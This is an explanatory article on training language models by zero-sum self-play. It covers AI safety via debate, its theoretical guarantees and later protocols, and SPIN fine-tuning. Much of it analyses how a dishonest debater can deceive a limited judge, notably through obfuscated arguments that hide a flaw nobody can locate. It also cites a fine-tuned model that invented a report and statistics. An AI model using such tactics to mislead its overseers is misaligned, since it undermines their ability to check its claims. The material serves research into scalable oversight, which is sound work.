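# Zero-sum self-play for language models without a judge of truth

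## What is zero-sum self-play, and what does the judge do in AI debate?

Zero-sum self-play trains an AI system by having it compete against copies of itself in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Programs trained this way matched the best human players at backgammon and surpassed them at chess and Go. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed applying the method to debate. Two copies of a model would argue about a question and a human judge would pick the winner, in the hope that telling the truth would be the way to win.

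Other researchers have since trained language models (the systems behind chatbots) on similar contests without such a judge. Instead, the rules of a board game, a file of example answers, or another model decides who wins. Some of the resulting models became better at mathematics. Whether the training also favours true statements depends on what earns the reward.

### Games, equilibria and values

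In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Matching pennies is about the smallest example. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then show it. Even keeps both pennies if they match, and Odd keeps both if they differ. The first number in each cell is Even's gain and the second is Odd's.

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
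| Even shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Even shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Any predictable habit loses money here. If Even always shows heads, Odd can show tails and win every round. The safe strategy for both is to toss the coin. When both do, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and game theorists call such a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium. The value of the game is the expected payoff that each side can secure with best play. In matching pennies it is zero, since tossing the coin guarantees Even an average of zero per round and no other strategy guarantees more. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, provided the players may randomise.

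Now suppose that Odd pays Even three pennies instead of one when both coins show heads. Changing only this payoff changes the equilibrium. Both players should now show heads only one time in three, and Even wins a third of a penny per round on average. In a training run, something has to assign the payoffs. We call it the referee, and it can be a person, a game engine, a data set or another model.

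### How a win changes a model

Nobody can write out a payoff table for Go, let alone for a conversation, so a program has to learn to play well by playing. In self-play, its opponent is a copy or an earlier version of itself. Both sides therefore start as beginners, and whenever one improves, the game gets harder for the other.

Self-play can fail to find the best strategy. In matching pennies, if each side only learns to beat the other's latest habit, both will keep switching between heads and tails and never settle on choosing by coin toss. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that announced the idea of debate, acknowledged that self-play had worked well in practice for Go and other games, but that no theory guaranteed it would find best play in debate.

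A single set of language model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can play both sides. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described a short debate in which one model would write an answer and then the counterargument to it, with the reward flipping in between.

The learning itself goes roughly as follows. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, draws one, and repeats. When the game ends, the referee returns a reward R, say +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. Reinforcement learning turns that number into a change in the weights. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms for doing so, the rule for each piece of text that a side wrote is

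change in weights ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log π(text | everything before it)

π is the probability that the model gave to the text, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability fastest. The baseline b is the average reward that this side has been getting. If a side wins 70 games in 100 and loses the other 30, its average is 0.4. A win then counts for +0.6 and makes the side's text somewhat more probable, while a loss counts for −1.4 and makes its text less probable, with an update more than twice as large.

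The referee's verdict affects this rule only through R. The rule makes every sentence in a winning transcript more probable, including false claims, whether or not the sentence helped win the game. Over many games, false claims become rarer only if the transcripts containing them tend to lose.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei had a particular difficulty in mind. People can train a system by rating its answers, but only as long as they can tell good answers from bad ones, and for a hard enough question they can't. So the proposal is to train a second system to point out what is wrong with the answer, let the first one reply, and have the person judge the exchange. In its simplest form the game has five parts:

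1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each agent maximises its own probability of winning.

(The two probabilities add up to one, strictly speaking, and not to zero. Subtracting a half from each fixes that and changes nothing about how to play.)

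The judge also needs an instruction in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Their running example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so at this point the judge would favor Bob. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge hadn't considered this, so Alice is now ahead. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent resigns because it has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind.

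Two friends planning a holiday would discuss many considerations and change their minds, but a debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches a point small enough for the judge to settle. If Alice uses her second turn to say that Hawaii would be better than either Alaska or Bali, she should lose, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska. The judge never has to compare all the destinations in the world, and may only have to decide how long it takes to get a passport.

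After training, the user can take the answer from step 2 without holding the debate, on the theory that an agent which expects a strong opponent will open with an answer it can defend. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also expected a model that predicts human verdicts to replace the human judge in most training games.

Only the judge connects the game to truth. If the judge were instructed to pick the funnier speaker, steps 1 to 5 would run as before and self-play would work just as well, but it would train the agents to be funny. Even with the right instruction, the hope that honest agents will win depends on the claim that, in this game and with these human judges, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

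### When the judge is the rules of Go

Irving and colleagues also viewed AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play, as an existing system very like debate, with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. If someone asks AlphaZero for the best move in a Go position, it can name one, but only a player of about the same strength could tell whether the move is good. However, a second copy of AlphaZero can answer with a countermove, and the two copies can keep playing until the game is over. Then even a novice can add up the score and see who won.

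So a referee need not be a person, and it need not know the answer to the question either. Nothing in the rules of Go ranks opening moves. They still work as a truth-tracking judge, which is to say a referee whose verdicts make the value of the game depend on the correct answer. Let two agents disagree about whether the first player can force a win from some position, and let them settle it by playing the position out. If a forced win exists, the agent who claimed it wins with best play. Rearrange the stones so that no forced win exists, and the same agent loses. (In debate proper, the value that matters is the value once both answers are on the table. Before that, neither side has committed itself to anything.)

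However, these truths are all about Go. The final score helps show which moves were good, but it can't help anyone choose between Alaska and Bali. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving made a related comparison between Go and debate. Each game of Go is zero-sum, but the players collectively learn which moves are best, and debate is supposed to do the same for answers to questions. The analogy seems right to me as far as it goes, but the players collectively learn whatever the scoring rewards.

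The limit is easier to see in games where the players talk. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on Adversarial Taboo. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to steer the conversation so that the defender says it by accident, while the defender tries to work out the word and announce it. A simple text check decides the winner. The defender wins with a correct guess and loses with a wrong one, but the check doesn't test whether anything else the players say is true. An attacker who tells the defender a string of falsehoods still wins if the defender says the word by accident.

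### Four replacements for the judge

Researchers have put at least four other kinds of referee in the judge's place:

- Game rules: Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had game software score tic-tac-toe, a very small form of poker and a simple negotiation game.
- Example answers: Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, trained a model to tell a fixed set of example answers from its own earlier attempts.
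- A preference model: Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, set responses against each other before a model that predicts which one a person would prefer.
- The model's own agreement: in *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), a model answers the same question several times and earns reward for matching its most common answer.

Some of these methods split the model into a proposer, which writes tasks, and a solver, which answers them. This split alone doesn't make the game zero-sum. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) makes it zero-sum by training the proposer to lower the solver's reward. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the proposer of a programming task is rewarded when the solver passes some but not all of the tests, so one side doesn't have to lose what the other gains.

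### A shared ancestor

The people who built these methods mostly trace them to game-playing programs. Chen and colleagues say that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero inspired self-play fine-tuning, and they trace the idea back to TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s, and to Arthur Samuel's work on checkers in 1959. Liu and colleagues trace a line from TD-Gammon through AlphaGo to OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. Cheng and colleagues also took AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero as models, and *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) starts its history of the field with AlphaZero.

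Debate has the same origin. Irving had been thinking about amplification, Christiano's scheme for answering a hard question by breaking it into easier ones. He had also been thinking about training one module to explain an answer, another to explain the explanation, and so on with no obvious end, which felt to him like "ridiculous epicycles". Then AlphaGo came out, and machine learning turned out to be very good at zero-sum games. If the first module looked for flaws in the answer, and the second looked for flaws in the first module's criticisms, the whole setup became a zero-sum game too.

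The bibliographies of the later methods suggest that the idea did not come from debate. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues cite the debate paper. The closest work that Chen and colleagues cite is a 2022 paper by William Saunders and colleagues on models that criticise their own output. For Liu and colleagues, it is a 2024 paper by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues on prover-verifier games, in which one model has to produce solutions that another can check. The three people who wrote the debate paper do appear in Chen and colleagues' references, but for a 2019 paper on training language models from human preferences.

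The papers document that debate and the newer methods developed separately from a common source. Debate may still have influenced the newer methods without being cited, since people also pick up ideas in conversation. The newer methods took from AlphaGo both the contest and the opponent that improves as the learner does. Their designers wanted more capable models and didn't need a judge who looks for the truth. Chen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they were the first to use self-play to improve large language models. That is compatible with debate having come six years earlier, because the machine-learning experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits and no language model.

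## Why would honesty win a debate before a judge?

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, a liar who meets an equally able opponent will usually get caught, so both agents do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They hope that both agents are honest in this way in every Nash equilibrium of the game, but they say that the claim may hold in some settings and fail in others, and that only experiments can show which.

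"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, one player argued for the right digit, the other argued for a wrong digit it had named in advance, and the two took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9 (a 5 passed off as an 8, for instance), probably because players could reveal only bright pixels. An honest player therefore couldn't point to a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright.

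Neither player could lie about a pixel, and debate depends on a similar constraint. Irving and colleagues note that two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever uncovers the coin.

### A judge for every problem in PSPACE

The theoretical support comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Suppose an algorithm H replaces the human judge and the debaters have unlimited computing power. H runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

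On its own, H can answer only the questions that it can work out itself. If one agent may submit an argument, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a completed sudoku. (Training a model by rating its answers is roughly this case.) An opponent extends the range further, since Alice now has to find a statement that survives every possible reply. With many turns, the condition is

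the answer is yes ⇔ ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(question, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Here ∃ means that Alice can find a statement, ∀ means "whatever Bob replies", and H = 1 means that the judge sides with Alice. The right-hand side therefore means that Alice can force a win. By a textbook theorem, every problem in PSPACE has this form for some polynomial-time H. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. This gives the theorem of Irving and colleagues that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge under whom best play gives the right answer.

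The theorem lets us choose a judge to fit each problem, but an AI company has to use the people it can hire. Irving and colleagues infer that past some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do. They don't claim to know whether people are past that threshold.

### Counting primes by halving

A prime-counting example shows how a weak judge can catch a lie about something far too big to check. Alice states how many primes there are below some large number, and how many of them lie in the lower and upper halves of the range. The two counts must add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of them must be false too. Bob names a false half, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until a single number is left.

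For example, Alice might claim that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 6 | 7 |
| 8–15 | 2 | 3 |
| 12–15 | 1 | 2 |
| 14–15 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |

Alice's true claims about the halves Bob left alone didn't help her. After four halvings, she was committed to 15 being prime, and the judge only had to notice that 15 = 3 × 5. A debate over all numbers of up to 100 binary digits, about 10³⁰ of them, takes only 100 halvings.

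If Alice starts with the true count, she can keep giving true counts for every smaller range, and Bob has no winning reply. The value of the game therefore depends on the true count, though the judge never learns it. The judge only has to do some addition and test one number for primality correctly. Bob has nearly all the difficult work, because he has to know the true count for every range that Alice might offer. The theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power to do this.

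### True statements and a wrong answer

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied debates in which the judge has limited patience. They define the debate error as the distance between the answer that wins the debate and the true answer. A debate promotes the truth if this error is zero under every Nash equilibrium.

In the simplest model, the world is a long list of features, and each question is about some combination of them. Each debater gives an answer, then reveals N features. All the revealed features are real, because the judge could test a false one and punish the liar. The judge updates on the revealed features, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. If the question depends on at most N features, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone.

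With fewer turns, the truth can lose badly. Suppose the question is whether ten features are all present. They are, but the judge initially gives each one even odds. Each debater may reveal five features. The honest debater reveals five of the ten, and the opponent reveals irrelevant ones. Five of the ten remain unseen, so the judge puts the chance that all ten are present at (½)⁵, or about 3%. The best answer to give in this debate is therefore "3%", although the right answer is 100%. Even though neither debater has said anything false, the debate error is 0.97.

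The judge is partly to blame for treating the revealed features as if they had been picked at random. If one of the ten had been missing, the opponent would have revealed it and won. A judge who thought about this would side with the honest debater. In the kind of debate Irving and colleagues had in mind, the honest debater could also say "all ten are there, show me one that isn't". Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that their model leaves out such general claims, which they think are probably critical to debate's success. So the example doesn't refute the 2018 argument, but it shows that a judge can reason correctly from true statements and still reward the wrong answer.

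They also suggest reversing the speaking order as a practical check. If the result depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate is probably not a reliable way to find the truth.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob's unlimited computing power turned out to matter a great deal. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found ways to counter several tricks that dishonest debaters used, such as evasion and ambiguous wording, but they couldn't counter one that they called the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*.

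Their illustration is close to the prime-counting game. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that factors exist. Alice nevertheless claims that there are none, arguing that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which. If he could, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, and nobody knows how to factor a number this large. So he has to guess. Once he picks a range without a factor in it, everything Alice says after that is true, and the judge sides with her.

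A liar can use Bob's excuse too. When Alice faces a long, correct argument, she can say that it must contain a mistake somewhere, though she can't say where. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, a debater who insists that it has a flaw, and no flaw in any step that anyone checks.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect factoring to fool a judge, since Bob could explain that factors are hard to find. They were more worried by ordinary physics problems. As far as they could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. The debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong, argues from it, and then defends that claim in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has made many false claims that support the wrong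 answer. Honest arguments were no easier to check. In two that they partly wrote out, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side.

Lying can be easier than refuting a lie, at least for debaters with limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that such debaters can establish an answer only if the argument for it is small enough to search for mistakes or fails only if it contains many mistakes. Later protocols have built on both conditions.

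### Writing out every step

In the main protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out her whole reasoning, step by step, in a form that a person could check. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. If the reasoning has T steps, an honest Alice and an honest Bob each carry it out once, Bob doing so to compare his results with hers. The judge answers a fixed number of questions however large T is. Alice can no longer hide a mistake inside a claim like "no factor below X", because she would have to write out the search.

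The payoff is simple. Alice receives the probability that the verifier accepts her claim, where the verifier is the judge together with the procedure for consulting one. Bob receives one minus that probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that

- if the claim is true, an honest Alice gets at least c, whatever Bob does;
- if the claim is false, an honest Bob holds Alice to at most s, whatever she does;
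- c is above ½ and s is below it.

Together, these conditions make the verifier a truth-tracking judge, because the game's value to Alice is at least c for true claims and at most s for false ones. This result is stronger than a statement about Nash equilibria, because an honest player can guarantee these bounds even against a liar with unlimited computing power. When the judge's answers contain no randomness, c is 1 and s is 0.

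Real judges disagree, so there is also a version of debate for uncertain verdicts. Suppose Alice reviews the studies on caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because of a methodological flaw. She has to state what share of people would agree that the flaw is there, say three quarters. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close to her estimate. For this version, c is 3/5 and s is 2/5. The proof also assumes that if every judgement shifts by at most δ in probability, the final conclusion shifts by at most Kδ, for some constant K. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² but not with the length of the reasoning. Even so, with the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 already requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though proofs of this kind rarely try to keep their constants small.

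*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's workload by how many bits of the transcript the judge has to read. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, that number grows at least as fast as log n, even when the judge may choose at random which bits to read.

The 2023 theorems depend mainly on two assumptions. One is about what counts as a correct answer. The theory models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers small questions, and defines the correct answer as whatever the full computation would produce with the oracle's help. If people are consistently wrong about some kind of step, honest play leads to their wrong conclusion with the same guarantee. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list flawed human judgement as an open problem.

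The other assumption is that Alice can write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be unrealistic, because an argument that is short for an AI can become impractically long once every step has to make sense to a person. We could break the problem down and examine only some of the parts, but that would make obfuscated arguments possible again.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

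Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, turned to robust arguments. (The protocol dates from 2025. The current version includes a fix by Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun for an error they found in the main theorem.) Alice is now the prover and splits her claim into q smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn. When the splitting ends, a human judge decides. If Alice named the right direction, she earns more the further off Bob's estimate was.

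Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten parts, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't exploit the flaw because she can't find it either. The part she picks is most likely true, so Bob's estimate was off by only 0.1. If she does the same one level down, he is off by about 0.01.

An honest Alice also needs protection, because Bob could defeat a good argument by doubting every part of it slightly. A condition called stability protects her. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For an argument that fails if any of its q parts fails, ρ is q. For an argument based on the majority of many studies, ρ can be much smaller. If two thirds of the studies support a drug, a quarter of those would have to be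 wrong before the majority flipped, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. Alice must also be able to correctly answer every smaller question that comes up.

Under these assumptions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers almost all questions correctly in any approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy and the follower then picks the best reply to it. This result is weaker than the 2023 guarantee in several ways. Bob may need a different strategy for each of Alice's, so in training he would have to keep adapting to her. The result holds on average over questions, so Alice can still answer a particular question incorrectly. Bob's computation may also grow with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts Alice uses at a time. This is a factor of about a billion for ten parts, so she can only use a few. The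 proof shows that a Bob of modest size exists, but it constructs him by a procedure that nobody could run, because it consults the true answers at each step. Training would still have to find him.

If the only correct argument Alice knows is unstable, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe way to fail, because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated lie. The problem clearly affects mathematical proofs, since one bad step can ruin them, so they suggest using machine-checked proofs there instead of debate.

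### Honesty as a dominant strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into parts and states an answer to each. Bob may object that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, and if he is right, she loses. If he doesn't object, he picks one part at random and the debate continues there.

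Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support some conclusion, and that most papers therefore support it. If the majority claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support the conclusion. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of finding one. If Alice had claimed 50 of 99 papers instead, a single wrongly counted paper could make the majority claim false, and Bob's chance of finding it might be only one in 50. Bob may object to an argument that depends on so few papers.

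For arguments of other shapes, Bob gives each part i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0. If reversing all the answers in a set would overturn Alice's conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. Bob chooses the weights with the smallest total that meets this condition. That total, called the fractional block sensitivity ρ, corresponds to the stability parameter of the earlier protocol. He then picks part i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would overturn it, so their weights add up to at least 1. Bob therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels of splitting, he catches the lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

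With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions would catch one 95% of the time. Checking every part of a three-level argument with 99 parts at each split would take about 970,000 judgements.

Honesty is a dominant strategy here, so neither side has to guess what the other will do. An honest Alice with a true claim and a suitable argument always wins. On each question, an honest Bob has at least the stated chance of catching a false claim, whatever Alice tries. Li and colleagues expect such an equilibrium to be much easier to reach in training than a Stackelberg equilibrium. However, their paper contains no training runs, and the incentive to be honest in one debate can be slight. In the example, if a win scores +1 and a loss −1, a lying Alice could average 0.97 per debate, compared with 1 for an honest Alice.

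The protocol is also about as good as any can be while the human judge remains a black box. Li and colleagues prove that any method that learns about human judgement only by asking questions needs on the order of ρᵈ of them. In the prime-counting game, a false count in either half makes the total wrong, so ρ is 2 at every split. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, Bob's random picks would catch Alice about once in 2¹⁰⁰ debates, while a Bob who knows all the counts would catch her every time. To do better with a Bob of limited power, a designer would need to know something about how the judge reaches a verdict, and a person's judgement can't be inspected the way a program's source code can.

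### The premises

The argument that self-play in debate will produce honest agents has three premises.

1. The judge's verdicts make the value of the game follow the truth. This is proved for idealised judges, under each protocol's conditions, and assumed for people. People often rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues worry that if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, no reply from Bob will help. They suggest using several judges, or training judges and testing them, and whether that is enough is an empirical question. If the premise fails, best play rewards whatever else sways the verdict.

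2. The honest side can find refutations at an acceptable cost. The 2018 theorem assumes this. For debaters with limited computing power, it fails on some arguments, provided that problems like factoring really are hard. It is proved for arguments that a debater can write out in full and, with the limits described above, for arguments that survive a few errors. How many of the arguments in medicine, law or programming are of either kind is an empirical question that no one has settled.

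3. Training gets close to equilibrium, and play close to equilibrium is honest. This is empirical, and none of the theorems covers it for real language models. Irving and colleagues describe one way it could go wrong: both agents learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to the first one that starts lying again. A pool of older opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but not always. They also call the hope that nearly optimal debaters will be honest "far from a solid argument".

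## What does self-play fine-tuning on example answers converge to?

Self-play fine-tuning converges to imitation of the example answers. Chen and colleagues introduced the method, also called SPIN, in January 2024. In each round, a new version of the model learns to distinguish the example answers from the previous version's answers, then writes the answers for the next round. If this works perfectly, the rounds end when the model's answers are indistinguishable from the examples, and therefore exactly as truthful.

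SPIN starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each example answer. Chen and colleagues found that another pass of supervised fine-tuning over the same data made their model slightly worse, even though its answers were still visibly poorer than the examples. They wanted to use the same data to improve the model further, without ratings from a person or a stronger model.

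### From two players to one loss

Call the prompt x, an example answer y, and an answer from the old model y′. The first player, the detector, needs a scoring function f that gives example answers high scores and the old model's answers low ones. It minimises the average of

ℓ( f(x, y) − f(x, y′) ), where ℓ(t) = log(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

This loss is close to zero when the example scores much higher than the old model's answer, and log 2 when the scores are equal.

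The second player, the opponent, wants to write answers that the detector takes for examples. It chooses a distribution p over answers that maximises

average of f(x, answer) − λ × KL(p ‖ p_old)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty keeps the opponent from changing too much in one round, and a larger λ means smaller changes. This problem has an exact solution:

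p(answer) ∝ p_old(answer) × exp( f(x, answer) / λ )

So far there are two players to train. Chen and colleagues reduce them to one by considering only scoring functions of the form

f(x, answer) = λ log [ p_new(answer) / p_old(answer) ]

where p_new is a language model. If we put this f into the opponent's solution, p_old cancels and the best opponent is p_new itself. Training the detector therefore also produces the next opponent, and a single loss remains:

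L = average of ℓ( λ log [p_new(y) / p_old(y)] − λ log [p_new(y′) / p_old(y′)] )

To lower the loss, the new model has to raise the example's probability, relative to the old model, by more than it raises the probability of the old model's own answer.

### Is it still a contest?

This loss looks almost the same as the one in direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a model on pairs of answers where a rater preferred one. DPO uses the preferred answer as y and the rejected answer as y′. SPIN always treats the example as the winner without comparing the two answers, even when the model's own answer is better. DPO also normally uses one fixed set of pairs, while SPIN generates new losing answers in every round.

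The two players in SPIN do the same jobs as the two networks in a generative adversarial network, where a generator produces samples, such as images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. But SPIN uses versions of the same language model from consecutive rounds as the players, instead of training two separate networks.

On paper, the game is close to zero-sum. With the simpler loss ℓ(t) = −t, the detector's payoff is the average score of the examples minus the average score of the opponent's answers. The opponent can only affect the second part, so apart from the KL penalty the two interests are exactly opposed. (Chen and colleagues chose the logistic loss because with the simple one the scores can grow without limit.)

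In practice, self-play fine-tuning involves little competition. The old model is frozen, its answers are just more training data, and training adjusts one set of weights to minimise one loss.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, put the second player back in order to analyse the method. In their version, a reward function r tries to score the examples above the model's answers, and the model tries to close the gap:

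max over r, min over models: average r(examples) − average r(model's answers)

Once the model matches the examples, the gap is zero for every possible r. The value of this game is therefore zero whether the examples are true or false, so a data set used this way does not serve as a judge of truth. Li and colleagues prove that play approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/√K over K rounds if the rewards are bounded, the loss is the simple one, and the model can reproduce the examples exactly. The guarantee covers the average of the models from all K rounds, but in practice people use the last one.

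### Where training stops

Theorem 5.2 of Chen and colleagues identifies the point at which the rounds stop changing anything. It assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the distribution of example answers, p_data, and that ℓ is convex and decreasing. Then

- if the old model already matches p_data, leaving the weights alone minimises the loss, for any λ ≥ 0;
- if it doesn't match, there is a choice of λ for which some other weights give a lower loss.

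For the first part, suppose that y and y′ come from the same distribution. Each pair of answers is then equally likely in either order. A change to the model that widens the gap in one order narrows it equally in the other. Because ℓ is convex, the average loss over the two orders can't be below ℓ(0), the loss of an unchanged model. For the second part, Chen and colleagues show that moving the model directly to p_data lowers the loss whenever λ is small enough.

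Theorem 5.4 describes a single round. If the loss is logistic, training minimises it completely, and the model can represent the result, then

p_new(answer) ∝ p_old(answer) × [ p_data(answer) / p_old(answer) ]^(1/λ)

Only two facts about an answer matter here: how often the examples contain it and how often the old model writes it.

### A prompt with a popular misconception

Suppose the prompt is "What happens to chewing gum if you swallow it?" and the only possible answers are the misconception that it stays in your stomach for seven years and the correct answer that it passes through in a few days. The misconception appears in 80% of the example answers. The model initially gives it 50% of the time, and λ is 2.

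With λ = 2, each answer's new probability is proportional to √(p_old × p_data). That gives √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63 for the misconception and √(0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.32 for the correct answer, which scale to 67% and 33%. The next round raises the misconception to 74%, and further rounds bring it closer to 80%. The table also shows models that start at 10% and 90%.

| Rounds | Start at 10% | Start at 50% | Start at 90% |
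|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 40% | 67% | 86% |
| 2 | 62% | 74% | 83% |
| 3 | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| 4 | 76% | 79% | 81% |

After two rounds, the model that usually answered the question correctly is mostly wrong. The model that started out wrong 90% of the time becomes more truthful with the same loss and data, because it was wrong more often than the examples.

The choice of λ matters more than Theorem 5.2 suggests. Each complete round multiplies the model's distance from the examples, measured in log-odds, by 1 − 1/λ. With λ = 2 the distance halves each round, and with λ = 1 it vanishes after one. With λ = ½ the model that starts at 50% alternates between 50% and 94% forever, and with λ below ½ the swings grow.

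Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for most of their training and raised it to 5 in the last round, when the model was close to convergence. At 0.1, a complete first round would move the odds of the misconception from even to about a million to one. Real training presumably stops far short of that, since each round makes two passes over the data at a very low learning rate. Theorem 5.4 therefore predicts the direction of SPIN's updates better than their size.

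### The 2024 results

Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a model with 7 billion parameters, using 50,000 prompts with their example answers. The average in this table covers six benchmarks, including GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions.

| Training | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
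| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 |
| One more pass of supervised fine-tuning | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 |
| SPIN, 1 round | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 |
| SPIN, 2 rounds | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 |
| SPIN, 3 rounds | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 |
| SPIN, 4 rounds | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 |
| DPO instead of SPIN | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 |

These scores are now of historical interest, since current models are far stronger. SPIN's higher average than DPO was notable at the time because the DPO model had learned from about 62,000 extra pairs of answers that GPT-4 had rated. SPIN's improvement shrank in every round, from 2.66 points to 0.19, as expected of a model approaching a fixed target.

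### Why TruthfulQA went up

A model that starts out less truthful than its examples will become more truthful by imitating them, like the model in the 90% column. A gain of 11 points on a truthfulness benchmark therefore doesn't by itself show that self-play rewards honesty.

That is probably what happened here. The example answers came from UltraChat, a collection of about 1.4 million dialogues generated with OpenAI's Turbo models, although Chen and colleagues call them human. The small model was therefore learning to write like a commercial chatbot, which may well have repeated fewer misconceptions.

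The model learned a cautious tone, among other things. One prompt was a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The starting model's answer gave invented percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. The example answer began with a disclaimer about having no current data. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer began with a similar disclaimer and gave no percentages.

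This kind of caution doesn't always make an answer more reliable. For a prompt about the economy of Horsham, the example answer contained only a disclaimer about having no recent data and a suggestion to check official statistics. After three rounds, the model's answer included a similar disclaimer, but then cited a 2019 PwC report with growth forecasts of 2.3% for the town and 2.8% for the region. Neither figure appears in the prompt or the example answer.

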